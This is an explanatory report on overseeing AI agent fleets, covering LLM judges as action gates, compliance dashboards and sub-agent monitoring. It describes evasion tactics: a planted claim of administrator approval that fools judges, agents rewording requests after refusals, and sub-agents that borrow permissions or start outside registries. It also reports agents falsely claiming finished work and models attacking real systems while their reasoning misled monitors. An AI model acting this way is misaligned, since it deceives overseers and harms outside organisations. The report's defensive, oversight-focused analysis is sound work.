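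Attackers can also write text to mislead the judge. Keeping each judge's threshold fixed, Ray added a short claim that an administrator had already approved the action. The miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the 11 judges tested, including Gemma, whose rate rose from 23% to 80%. The two Claude models missed somewhat fewer violations than before, although the sample was too small to be sure of the difference. Such a claim would not affect the daily cap or the revocation rule, since neither depends on what the text says.

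### A million actions a day

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 100 are violations. Its judge misses 5% of violations and wrongly blocks 1% of proper actions, which is much better than Gemma's results on the AgentDojo requests. The gate stops 95 violations and lets five through, but it also stops about 10,000 of the 999,900 proper actions.

Fewer than one in a hundred blocked actions is then a real violation. At two minutes each, reviewing all the blocked actions would take about 336 hours, a full day's work for 42 people. A reviewer who approved everything without reading would be right 99% of the time but would let all 95 violations through.

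This happens because violations are rare, so a somewhat better judge does not help much. To keep false blocks from outnumbering the violations it catches, the company would need a false-block rate of about one in 10,000. Low rates seem possible. Anthropic's monitor blocked about one in 47,000 agent decisions, so it blocked at most that share by mistake. But a monitor can also have a low false-block rate because it misses many violations.

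A company can reduce false blocks further by sending the judge fewer actions. If only 20,000 of the million actions are emails to people outside the company, and only those need the judge, the same 1% rate produces about 200 false blocks. An exact rule can select those emails by the recipient's address.

### Blocking changes what comes next

So far, the calculation assumes that the check doesn't affect which actions the agent proposes. But after a refusal, the agent may give up, ask for help, or look for another way to finish its task.

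Repeated attempts can get past an imperfect judge. If the judge has an independent 5% chance of missing each violation, an agent that tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts aren't independent, though. A judge that has refused a call will probably refuse an identical one, while an agent that rewords its request after each refusal may have a higher chance of success than 64%.

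Ray tested the effect by letting a small agent work through AgentDojo tasks that contained hidden malicious instructions. Each arrangement ran for 949 episodes.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| Judge with 3 billion parameters | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters, higher threshold | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |

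The smaller judge prevented most attacks by blocking most calls. In the 560 episodes of office tasks, such as email and calendars, no attack succeeded even without a gate. The gate still blocked 85% of the calls in those episodes, and the share of completed tasks fell from 26.4% to 16.3%. The larger judge interfered much less, but its effect on attacks across all the tasks was so small that it could be due to chance.

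A second experiment ran the same 389 episodes with and without each gate and compared the results episode by episode. With the smaller judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and five only with it. With the larger judge, 29 succeeded only without the gate and 22 only with it. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking steered the agent into attacks it would otherwise have avoided.

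But some of them may be chance. In these same task groups, 45 attacks succeeded without a gate in the first experiment and only 38 in the second, so the results varied even with no gate. The general point does not depend on these numbers. Ray also describes two imaginary systems that behave identically until the gate blocks something, after which one finishes safely and the other proposes a new violation. Testing without the gate could never tell them apart, so a company that wants to know what a gate will do has to run its agents with the gate switched on. A trial that only logs what the gate would have blocked can reveal false blocks, but not what the agents would have done after a refusal.

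### Many small risks

Kaptein and colleagues describe the information needed to check a rule by treating each rule as a function π(A, P, s*, Σ) that gives the probability that the next action would break it. A is the agent, P is its execution path so far, s* is the action it proposes, and Σ is the shared state, meaning facts about the whole fleet that no single agent's path contains.

Ordinary access control uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. A rule that requires approval before an external email also needs the agent's path, meaning its steps so far, to check whether anyone has approved the email. A bank's rule that keeps its advisers' confidential information away from its traders needs the shared state, because the information might pass from one agent to another. For most rules, the engine can keep a few running facts, such as the number of steps so far or the most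 sensitive data the agent has accessed, instead of rereading the whole path each time.

Some rules give a score between 0 and 1. One example rates an outgoing message by the most sensitive data the agent has accessed. If that data was at level 3 on a scale of 5, the score is 0.6. The engine combines the scores of all the rules as

v = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ),

where p₁ to pₙ are the individual scores. If the rules are independent, v is the probability that the action breaks at least one of them.

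Suppose an email scores 0.03 on each of 20 rules, meaning a 3% chance of violating each one. Then v is 1 − 0.97^20, or about 0.46. A company that blocks everything above 0.4 would stop the email, although its score on every rule is low. If most of its agents' customer emails contain the same mildly suspicious features, nearly all of this work would stop. Raising the threshold to 0.6 would let the emails through, but it would also allow any action that has a 50% chance of violating one rule and no chance of violating the others.

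The figure is even less reliable because it assumes that violations are independent. The real probability could be as low as 3% if all 20 rules react to the same thing, such as an address outside the company, or as high as 60% if no two violations ever coincide. Kyvvu's own engine treats the scores as severity ratings, which have not yet been compared with actual violation rates. Multiplying such ratings as if they were probabilities gives a number with no clear meaning. Kaptein and colleagues call the lack of calibration their central open problem, and solving it would require many execution paths in which people have marked the real violations.

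They expect most rules in practice to be simple tests that give either 0 or 1. The formula then gives 1 if the action breaks any rule and 0 if it breaks none, however many rules there are. Similarly, Schneider found that monitors that stop programs enforce all of their rules at once when they work together. For rules that need a graded score, a company could set a separate threshold for each instead of adding small suspicions together.

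### Five cases in which every step is allowed

Forrester proposes five tests for a company's governance platform. In each, an agent's individual actions are permitted but the result is not what the company wanted. Depending on the test, a gate would need a longer memory, a wider view of the fleet, or the ability to judge meaning to catch the problem.

The gate can catch a split payment if it keeps a record of earlier transfers. The company allows at most $1,000 per transaction, and an agent that has to pay $5,000 makes five transfers of $1,000. A running total for each recipient would catch this, like the daily cap in Ray's example. A total for each invoice would be better, because the company may have made five genuine purchases from the same supplier. If five different agents each make one transfer, the gate has to add up the transfers from all of them.

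In another test, a support agent with access to individual customer records retrieves 200 of them one at a time and compiles them into a database, although nobody has permission to export that many at once. A gate with memory can count the records and stop the agent at 50, but an agent that helps 200 customers on a busy day would hit the same limit. Telling the two apart requires judging what the records are for. The company could avoid much of this judgement by permitting a lookup only if the customer has an open support request.

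To enforce a limit on repeated contact, an outside check only needs to count messages across all the agents. Suppose company policy allows one message per customer per day, but five agents responsible for different products each write to the same customer. Each agent obeys its own limit, yet the customer receives five messages. With a single counter for each customer, shared by all the agents, the check would allow the first message and block the other four. Keeping that counter accurate when the agents run in many places is a separate problem.

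Rules against selective information are harder to enforce. For example, an agent might ask a procurement manager to approve a vendor, mentioning its low price, fast delivery and existing relationship with the company but omitting a pending lawsuit and a failed quality audit. An outside check can confirm that the manager approved the request, but deciding whether the summary was fair requires judging its meaning. The company can enforce part of the rule exactly by having the platform attach the vendor's legal and audit records to every request, whatever the agent writes. This only covers facts that somebody thought to include in advance.

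In the remaining test, a user asks for the cheapest cloud provider that meets the company's requirements. The agent learns that some providers are easier to move to, gradually gives more weight to speed, and recommends one that costs 40% more. Each step was permitted and the recommendation is defensible, but it isn't what the user asked for. To catch this, a checker must remember the original request and judge whether the work still serves it. If someone had turned the request into a precise criterion at the start, such as the lowest price among compliant offers, a simple comparison would have been enough.

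Kaptein and colleagues point out that a rule that checks each step separately may also miss gradual change, because every step can stay below the threshold. They suggest comparing an agent's scores over many tasks with an earlier baseline, but say that nobody has settled how much drift should count as a problem.

Forrester writes that vendors have not yet solved these cases. In principle, a gate can catch the split payment and the repeated contact, because it can check both exactly with counters. Selective information and the drifting goal would remain difficult even for a perfectly built gate, except where people can replace the judgement they require with a record or a number.

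### Whether the agent meant the right thing

Some vendors state this limit themselves. In *Faramesh*, Fatmi (2026) says that Faramesh Labs' gate establishes whether an action is authorised, not whether the intention behind it was correct. Fatmi excludes intention deliberately, arguing that a gate that interpreted meaning would lose its main guarantees, which are that its verdicts are deterministic, that an auditor can replay them, and that no action can bypass the gate.

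The gate first converts each proposal into a standard form, keeping facts such as the actor, operation, target and amounts, and discarding the agent's explanation. Three differently worded requests to deploy a payments service thus become the same record. The verdict depends only on this record, the policies and the current state of the system, so two agents proposing the same action for different reasons get the same verdict. If the factory needs air filters and its purchasing agent orders 200 fuel filters from an approved supplier for €4,200, such a gate could approve the order.

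The conclusion is sound for a gate that works like this, but it assumes, among other things, that every action passes through the gate. Fatmi defines coverage by the share of execution attempts that took effect without valid authorisation, and measured 99.93% coverage in normal operation, which means that seven in every 10,000 attempts bypassed the gate. Yet the paper reports that none of its deliberate attempts to bypass the gate succeeded. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests that the test introduced, but this does not explain why any of them took effect. The measurements come from the developer's own test on a single computer.

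Another premise is that the standard form captures what matters about an action. This is reasonable for a tool with fixed fields, but actions with the same effect can still produce different records. The gate carries out identical actions only once unless a policy allows repeats. This rule would stop four of five identical $1,000 transfers, but it would not stop any of the five if their amounts differed by a cent. It might also block a genuine second payment of the same amount. A running total, which the gate also supports, would better handle a payment split into several transfers.

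The claim that interpreting meaning would destroy the guarantees is less convincing. When a person approves an action, Fatmi's gate adds the approval to the system's state and evaluates the action again. It could add a judge's score in the same way, and an auditor could then replay the decision from the stored score. Judges are unreliable because they make mistakes, and even a perfectly consistent judge can repeat the same mistake.

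The state could also include the factory's original purchase request. The gate would then compare the item codes and refuse the fuel filters, without any information about the agent's reasoning. This would only establish that the order matches the request. If someone had entered the wrong code in the request, the gate would refuse the air filters and let the fuel filters through.

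## What does a compliance dashboard say about behaviour nobody observed?

A green mark on a dashboard describes only the actions that the platform tested, so Mavračić is right that a screen can show "all systems green" while agents break rules that nobody is checking. How much this matters depends on how many actions go untested, which a company can often estimate.

### From 10,000 actions to one green mark

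Suppose the factory's agents take 10,000 actions in a week and the dashboard shows 100% compliance. Tracing that figure to its source might give the following.

| Stage | Actions left | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Agents act | 10,000 | Nothing yet |
| The registry lists the agent | 9,000 | Actions by agents that nobody registered |
| The log contains the action | 8,000 | Actions that took a route the platform does not log |
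| The platform tests the action against a rule | 2,000 | Actions that no rule covers or nobody selected |
| The dashboard summarises the results | One green mark | How many actions the platform tested, and which ones |

The 100% therefore refers to 2,000 actions, a fifth of the total. Every number behind the green mark may still be correct.

An agent an engineer runs on a laptop might have taken the thousand actions missing from the registry. Registered agents can leave gaps too, since code they write may bypass the tools the company logs. Some software also stores sub-agents' records separately from the main agent's.

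Even when an action is logged, the entry may show little about it. A script that makes 300 payments reaches the gate as one tool call and may also appear in the log as one entry. If the log has 1,000 entries and the other 999 each record a single action, the script made 300 of the 1,299 actions, or 23%. A reviewer who reads 100 entries at random has only a 10% chance of picking the script. The bank's own records would show every payment.

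In this example, testing leaves out more actions than any other step. The platform might test only the 2,000 payments, because a limit on amounts is easy to write as a rule, and leave 6,000 emails, searches and file changes unexamined. The factory would then learn nothing about those 6,000 from the result. If an auditor had instead picked 2,000 actions at random from the log, a clean result would be evidence about all 8,000 logged actions.

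The summary can also make missing data look like compliance. If a server stops sending records, no violations arrive from it, so a mark that turns red only when violations arrive will stay green.

### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives an early account of the information that would fill these gaps. It defines visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used, and proposes three measures to increase it.

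An agent identifier shows that an AI agent took part in an interaction, and may also show which one. For example, a request to a bank could carry a short label linked to an "agent card" that lists the underlying model, the agent's permissions and the people responsible for it. The bank could refuse requests without a label, and an investigator could trace a suspicious payment to the company responsible.

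Real-time monitoring means analysing an agent's activity as it happens, so that someone can step in. It does not require storing the activity, which helps customers who want to keep their data private. But it can only catch problems that are immediately recognisable, such as an exceeded spending limit or a leak of sensitive information.

Activity logs record an agent's inputs and outputs for later investigation, in brief summaries, full detail or anything in between. Chan and colleagues want both the company that runs the agent and the providers of its tools to keep logs, because each sees different information. If a factory's agent makes a payment through a bank, the factory's log shows what led to the payment and the bank's log shows what the payment did. Some harms appear slowly, so companies may need to keep the logs long after the agent has stopped running.

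Vendors have since built versions of all three, including Microsoft's registry, AWS's gateway with its logs, and Anthropic's two monitors. With these tools, an organisation mainly learns about its own agents. Chan and colleagues also wanted banks, websites and regulators to be able to recognise agents from elsewhere, but a company's internal registry does not let them do that.

In 2024, Chan and colleagues acknowledged two limits that remain relevant. First, people can run downloadable agents on their own hardware, as they do with OpenClaw. Cloud companies might notice a very large deployment from its use of computing power, but one installation on a laptop would hardly stand out. Second, detailed logs can expose users' private lives and companies' secrets, so some gaps are deliberate. Google's no-logging option for business customers, as described in the 2024 paper, kept records for only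 72 hours.

### What agents report about their own work

A log is much weaker evidence if it repeats the agent's own account. An agent might write that it has paid an invoice, and the dashboard might count the task as completed, without anyone checking the bank account.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared what agents told customers with what the database contained. The agents handled simulated requests to airlines, shops and a telecoms company, such as refunds and flight changes. They failed in 1,730 of 9,876 conversations. In 616 of those failures, the agent told the customer that it had done the job, for example by announcing a refund that the database had no record of. Advani identified these claims by searching the closing messages for certain phrases, and people who checked a sample of 200 failures agreed with 91.5% of the labels.

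False claims made up 45% of the failures for airlines and 47% for shops, but only 3% for the telecoms company, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. The difference suggests that agents make fewer false claims when someone else can verify them. But only the telecoms setting allowed this check, and its tasks also differed from the others. Advani says more such settings are needed to establish the cause.

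An agent may also give an account of its work that its own records contradict. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as a company's code before a release, and to say what they had covered. The researchers then checked which files the models had opened, leniently counting a file as opened if the model had seen a single line that appeared in no other file.

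| Result | Runs | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opened every file | 366 | 32.1% |
| It missed files and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% |
| It missed files and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% |
| It missed files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% |

A dashboard that marked a review as complete unless the agent admitted a gap could show up to 988 of these 1,140 reviews as complete, although the agents had opened every file in only 366. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

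Tests on other kinds of work gave similar results, although they measured different things. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026), one combination of agent and model reported success on every task, but people who checked the results by hand confirmed 57%. In *RUIBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate robots, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code claimed success at the end of 82.1% of its failed attempts, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex did so in 70.9%. Telling the agents when a single action had failed reduced false claims only slightly, because a robot can carry out each movement correctly and still not complete the task.

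Ordinary users run into this as well. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which sorted user-reported failures, found 679 cases (10.3%) in which an agent misrepresented what it had done. One user discovered that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, despite reporting that it had. Such counts leave out false reports that nobody discovered, so they do not show how common the problem is.

#### Checking the account against the world

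A company might ask another model to read the record and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five such judges, and they did poorly. The chance that a judge rated a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one never exceeded 0.65, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages as proof of success. Newer models may do better, but a simple program that looked for word patterns reached 0.83 on new tasks. It was trained on conversations with known outcomes, so a company would first need to verify many outcomes itself.

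Checking the result seems more promising than rereading the agent's account of what it did. In part of *RUIBench*, a fresh model that examined images of the final scene detected about 70% of Claude Code's failures. For the factory, the equivalent would be checking the bank's records for the payment.

Checking an agent's report against a record helps only if the agent didn't write the record. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reported a confirmed flight booking without taking the page snapshot that would have shown it, then entered two flights in the user's calendar. The report matched the calendar because the agent had written both, so only the airline could have confirmed the booking.

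Admissions of failure appear more reliable than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested whether coding agents could build other agents to order. In two of its three kinds of task, the records contradicted nine final reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a company with limited time should check claims of success first.

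### How much a clean sample can prove

Suppose a reviewer draws n actions at random and finds no violations. If a share p of all the actions are violations, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, which is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. With 10,000 clean actions, the bound is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. A fleet that takes a million actions a day could produce a clean sample of this size and still commit about 300 violations a day.

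This bound covers only the actions that the reviewer could have drawn. If a share u of all actions is never observed, the bound for the whole fleet becomes

(1 − u)(3/n) + u.

The formula applies 3/n to the observed part and assumes that every unobserved action is a violation. With 10,000 clean actions in the sample and 5% of all actions unobserved, it gives 0.95 × 0.0003 + 0.05, or about 5.03%. The sample cannot rule out that all the unobserved actions are violations, though few people would expect that. It is also unsafe to assume that unobserved actions resemble the observed ones, because an employee who doesn't register an agent may also ignore other rules.

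Checking more of the observed actions barely lowers the bound. A sample of a million actions with no violations would lower it from 5.03% to just over 5%. Reducing the unobserved share to 1% would lower it to about 1.03%, even with the original sample of 10,000 actions.

A small sample of the unobserved actions can help even more. The factory could ask its bank and its email provider for records of actions that its own platform did not log. If these records covered the entire unobserved 5%, and 300 randomly chosen actions from them were clean, the bound for that part would be 1%. The bound for the whole fleet would fall to about 0.08%, though with slightly lower confidence, because either of the two estimates could be wrong.

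In the factory's case, 20% of the actions never reached the log. If an auditor chose the 2,000 tested actions at random from the log, the bound is 0.8 × 0.0015 + 0.2, or about 20%. If the platform tested only payments, the other 8,000 actions count as unobserved, and the bound is 80%. The dashboard would show 100% compliance in both cases.

All of this assumes that the test detects every violation in the sample. If it detects only half of them, the bound rises from 3/n to 6/n. The bound also applies only to the period the sample came from, because a new model or a changed instruction can alter how the agents behave afterwards.

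### Estimating how many agents are missing

A company can't count its unregistered agents by looking at its registry. A 2026 survey by the consulting firm KPMG, cited by Kaptein and colleagues, found that 75% of leaders at large companies named security, compliance and auditability as the most critical requirements for deploying agents. The survey did not measure how many agents those companies had failed to register.

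With two separate lists, a company can make its own estimate of how many agents it has. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a later catch. Suppose a company has 400 agents in its registry. Its security team then searches for login credentials that are used as an agent would use them, for example hundreds of times an hour, and finds 300 agents, of which 200 are also in the registry.

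The search has found 200 of the 400 registered agents, or half. If it also finds half of the unregistered ones, its 300 agents are half of the fleet, so the fleet has

400 × 300 / 200 = 600 agents.

The two lists together contain 500 different agents, which leaves about 100 on neither.

The weak point is the assumption that the search finds registered and unregistered agents equally often. The only certainty is that the search found 100 unregistered agents. The same two lists could come from fleets of very different sizes, depending on how many unregistered agents the search missed.

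| Share of unregistered agents that the search found | Agents in the fleet | Agents on neither list |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of 600 (17%) | 1,000 | 500 |
| 100 of 200 (50%) | 600 | 100 |
| 100 of 120 (83%) | 520 | 20 |

A share as low as 17% is quite plausible. Careful teams tend both to register their agents and to give them company credentials, which the search can find. A side project run from an employee's personal account is likely to be on neither list. The overlap between the lists therefore makes the search look more thorough than it is, and the estimate comes out too low.

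The estimate can also be too high. This happens if the security team starts with departments that rarely register anything, because it will then find unregistered agents more easily than registered ones. It also happens if an agent has different names on the two lists and nobody notices that they refer to the same agent.

Random variation matters much less, since by a standard calculation it would move the estimate of 600 by only about 35 in either direction. A company would therefore gain more from a third list of a different kind, such as bills from model providers, than from a more precise calculation. Even three lists would miss an agent that runs a local model on a private computer with its owner's personal accounts.

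A count of agents also doesn't measure how much they do. The 100 missing agents might be abandoned experiments that do almost nothing, or one of them might send more emails than all the registered agents together. The company needs coverage figures for both agents and actions.

### Incidents that nobody saw at the time

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on cybersecurity exercises. It deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The institute has found no resulting harm and warns that these conditions differ from ordinary use.

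The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of 28 July, general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of the testing systems, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI acknowledges that it had no dedicated real-time monitoring of the evaluation, which could have flagged the behaviour sooner. A dashboard for the evaluation that relied on general security alerts would have shown no sign of the behaviour for three days.

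Reading a few runs might not have helped. Someone who picked 20 of the 122 at random would have missed all ten about 15% of the time. The chance is the product of ten fractions,

(102/122) × (101/121) × … × (93/113) ≈ 0.15,

where each fraction is the chance that one more of the ten runs is outside the sample. The reader would have needed 31 runs to reduce this chance below 5%.

An average over all the runs would also have hidden which model was mostly responsible. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, or 21% of the 43 in which it took part. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the tenth, out of its 35 runs. The other five models took no such actions in their 44 runs combined, but by the rule above their true rate could still be nearly 7%.

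#### A search that left something out

Anthropic found three incidents involving its own models only after OpenAI disclosed, on 21 July, that OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company began to review its past tests on 23 July and found the incidents the next day. In each, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems. The earliest had happened in April, about three months before. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before it published the findings on 30 July, and neither had noticed anything.

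The review covered 141,006 runs, and the incidents involved six of them. Someone who read 10,000 runs at random would have had a 64% chance of missing all six. The only reliable way to find them was to check every run, which required a complete list of the runs.

In August, while preparing records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic discovered a set of runs that its search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January. *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, dates the disclosure to 9 September. Reading the 141,006 runs more carefully could not have revealed this incident, because it was not among them.

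Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. Claude found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. AISI has also been reviewing its records, and had scanned about 40,000 older transcripts by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

#### When the monitor believes the agent

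The incidents also show how an agent's account can mislead the people and programs that review it. In July, Anthropic wrote that its models had attacked real systems because they believed these were part of a simulation. It based this explanation largely on the models' written reasoning. Anthropic later said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were.

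Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three incidents it had examined in depth. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. But those that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as a simulation in which nobody could be harmed. Anthropic ran these tests itself and already knew what to look for.

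AISI's researchers reached a similar conclusion about the incident in their own tests. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The paper warns that such justifications could make monitoring harder. A platform that tests an agent's explanations instead of its actions may therefore mark the most important cases as compliant.

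### What to put on the dashboard

Dashboards are still useful. The factory can use the registry to find out whom to call when something goes wrong and which agents no longer have an owner. Trends can reveal a change worth investigating, such as a sudden rise in refused payments. The factory should first check that coverage has stayed the same, since connecting 50 more agents to the platform would also increase the number of refusals.

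The records behind a dashboard are most valuable after an event. Anthropic could find a January incident in August only because it had kept the transcripts. The incident would probably have remained unknown if Anthropic had deleted them after 72 hours.

To make the green mark informative as well, the factory could display four more figures next to it.

| Figure | What the factory might display | Why it matters |
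|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The platform logged 8,000 of an estimated 10,000 actions | It limits what any test of the log can prove |
| Sampling rule | An auditor drew 500 logged actions at random | A sample that the agents' own team picked may leave out the difficult cases |
| Age of data | The oldest connection last sent records three days ago | An interrupted feed otherwise looks like a week without violations |
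| Independent checks | The bank confirmed 497 of 500 payments that agents reported | It compares the agents' accounts with a record they did not write |

The estimate of 10,000 actions cannot come from the platform's own log, which contains only the actions the platform recorded. The factory would have to add up the records of the systems on which its agents act, including the bank, the mail server and the supplier database. It can also check the agents' reports against these records. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) cites a similar recommendation by Tang and colleagues that every status report in software work be tied to the commands the agent ran, the changes it made to files and the state of the system afterwards.

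The three unconfirmed payments are more useful to the head of procurement than the green mark because someone can investigate them. They may be delayed at the bank, or an agent may have reported payments it never made.

### Rewarding a green score

If managers receive a bonus for a green score, some will improve their agents. Others may find it easier to leave a risky agent out of the registry, stop logging a troublesome tool or choose a test that every action passes. Each of these steps improves the score without changing what any agent does, and makes the agents' behaviour harder to see.

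Suppose a company has 100 departments, of which 80 keep their agents within the rules. At first, 95% of these 80 show green on the dashboard, as do 30% of the 20 that break the rules. This gives 76 + 6 = 82 green departments, of which 93% follow the rules. Then the company introduces a bonus for green scores, and the departments that break the rules learn how to get them 90% of the time. There are now 76 + 18 = 94 green departments, of which 81% follow the rules.

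The chance that a department followed the rules was already 80% before anyone looked at the dashboard. Once the company pays a bonus for green marks, more of the screen is green, but a green mark barely changes that estimate. The mark would have remained informative if the bonus had instead led most of the 20 departments to fix their agents, so the effect depends on whether it is easier to fix the agents or to get a green mark without fixing them.

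Smyth and colleagues point to recent work suggesting that reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results, can make models more sensitive to what they predict a grader will reward, sometimes at the expense of honesty. An agent rewarded in training for appearing to finish tasks would send the dashboard more reports of finished tasks.

A company can weaken the incentive to switch off logs by scoring departments on the upper bound from the earlier formula instead of the pass rate. Switching off a log would then worsen the score by increasing the unobserved share. This works only if someone outside the department estimates that share, such as an internal auditor with access to the bank's and the mail server's records. Otherwise, the department could report that it observes everything.

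## Why is an agent that creates other agents hard to monitor centrally?

A platform can record every sub-agent that starts through its own software, but the list may not show whose task each one is doing, whose permission it is using, what it has learned or whether it is still running. An agent that can run code may also start others that never appear on the list. Mavračić is wrong to suggest that oversight collapses simply because one agent creates ten more, since the platform can record any number of sub-agents that start through its software.

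### How a sub-agent starts

Suppose the factory's purchasing agent runs on OpenClaw and wants a sub-agent to get a quote for 200 air filters. The model requests the sub-agent with a tool call, as it would for any other action. According to OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, the software then opens a new session and records which session started it and whether the request came from the installation's owner. The software writes these facts itself, so the model can't alter them in its request.

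The sub-agent inherits a copy of the rules that applied to the person behind the request. It keeps that copy even if the person's rules later change, although current restrictions on the whole installation still apply. It can also fall back on logins that all the installation's agents share, and no setting prevents this.

A sub-agent depends largely on its parent for information about the job. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent without mentioning the departure airport or the class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. If the chatbot had passed on the request in a form with an empty field for the airport, the booking agent would have stopped to ask.

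When an OpenClaw sub-agent finishes, it reports to its direct parent, which combines the reports it receives and passes the result up one level. The installation keeps each sub-agent's transcript separately. A company has the full record if the installation is on its server, but has no record of an installation on an employee's laptop unless it arranges to receive copies.

Cloudflare's *Sub-agents* describes a toolkit for building agents on the company's cloud service, where sub-agents can last much longer. The developer's code calls a sub-agent by name, and the same name always reaches the same sub-agent, which might manage a single project for months. The sub-agent receives a specific request, such as a search query, and returns the result. Its database is separate from its parent's.

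Cloudflare's software keeps a list of each parent agent's sub-agents and can give any sub-agent its full line of ancestors, starting from the top. However, the list leaves out deleted sub-agents, and deletion permanently wipes their databases. Anyone who wants to investigate a deleted sub-agent therefore needs to have copied its records elsewhere.

### How large a tree can grow

An agent and all the sub-agents that descend from it form an agent tree. If every agent above the lowest level starts b sub-agents, and there are d levels below the main agent, the number of sub-agents is

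b + b² + … + b^d = b(b^d − 1)/(b − 1).

If each agent creates eight sub-agents, five levels of sub-agents add up to 8 + 64 + 512 + 4,096 + 32,768 = 37,448. A single instruction could then produce more agents than the about 30,000 that Anthropic reported running at one time on its most-used internal platform.

OpenClaw allows five levels of sub-agents by default, but only five active sub-agents per session. A separate limit allows eight of a session's sub-agents to run at once, which is easy to mistake for the number a session can have. To reach 37,448 sub-agents, an administrator would have to raise the limit on active sub-agents from five to eight.

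| Levels | Active sub-agents per agent | Largest possible tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 30 |
| 5 (default) | 5 (default) | 3,905 |
| 5 | 8 | 37,448 |
| 5 | 20 (highest setting) | 3,368,420 |

These are upper limits, and real trees should be far smaller, because every sub-agent costs money and few tasks divide into thousands of parts. OpenAI says its models launch "a small number" of sub-agents when they have a tool for doing so. The limits matter mainly when something goes wrong, for example when each sub-agent treats its own small task as too large and splits it again.

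OpenClaw's limits apply to each session, and each sub-agent that starts others gets its own allowance, so the limits don't add up to a fixed limit on the whole tree of agents. Reid and colleagues recommend that the platform also set a ceiling on the total number of sub-agents active at once. With a ceiling of 100 and five sub-agents per agent, the tree could fill its first two levels, which hold 30, and then add only 70 of the 125 possible on the third. If each agent could start 20 sub-agents instead, the tree would have a different shape but the same maximum of 100 active sub-agents.

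A ceiling of this kind keeps the tree small enough to inspect at any given moment, but it does not limit how many sub-agents start over time. If each one runs for 15 minutes and is immediately replaced, 100 places allow 9,600 starts a day. Reading that day's transcripts at two minutes each would take 320 hours.

Most sub-agents in a large tree are also far from the main agent, which is the one people talk to. In a full tree with OpenClaw's default settings, 3,125 of the 3,905 sub-agents are on the lowest level, and only five report directly to the main agent.

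### Five things a monitor can lose

A central monitor can lose track of a sub-agent's existence, ancestry, authority, context or lifetime. It can lose track of any one of these but not the others, so a complete list of sub-agents solves only part of the problem.

If nothing registers a sub-agent, the monitor has no record that it exists. For example, the purchasing agent might write a script that starts another agent on the same server, outside the governance platform. If the new agent uses the purchasing agent's login, the mail server will record its emails under the purchasing agent's name. Reid and colleagues recommend a separate identifier for every running copy of an agent, not just for each type. Otherwise, 200 logged calls by "the purchasing agent" could have come from one agent or four.

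Ancestry refers to whose task the sub-agent serves. For example, the registry might list a sub-agent that has ordered filter samples from a new supplier. If the purchasing agent that created it was handling 40 requests that day, the head of procurement also needs to know which request led to the order. Otherwise, she can't tell whether anyone wanted the samples.

Even a recorded link between a sub-agent and its parent can go out of date. If a user resets the parent's conversation in OpenClaw, any remaining sub-agent still points to the old version. Before a sub-agent can read the user's private memory, OpenClaw checks every link up to the top of the tree. If any link is out of date, it refuses access and logs a warning. Resetting the sub-agent does not repair the link, so someone has to start a new one from the current conversation. The check shows that software can verify a sub-agent's ancestry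 without relying on what the sub-agent says.

The monitor loses authority when it can't tell whose permission an action relied on. Reid and colleagues describe how an agent that lacks permission for an action could start a sub-agent that has it. For example, the purchasing agent might not be allowed to change suppliers' bank details, but it might be able to start a sub-agent from the accounts department that is. The log would show an authorised agent making a permitted change. Shared logins cause a similar problem, because a supplier's website would record the same user name for the purchasing agent and all its sub-agents.

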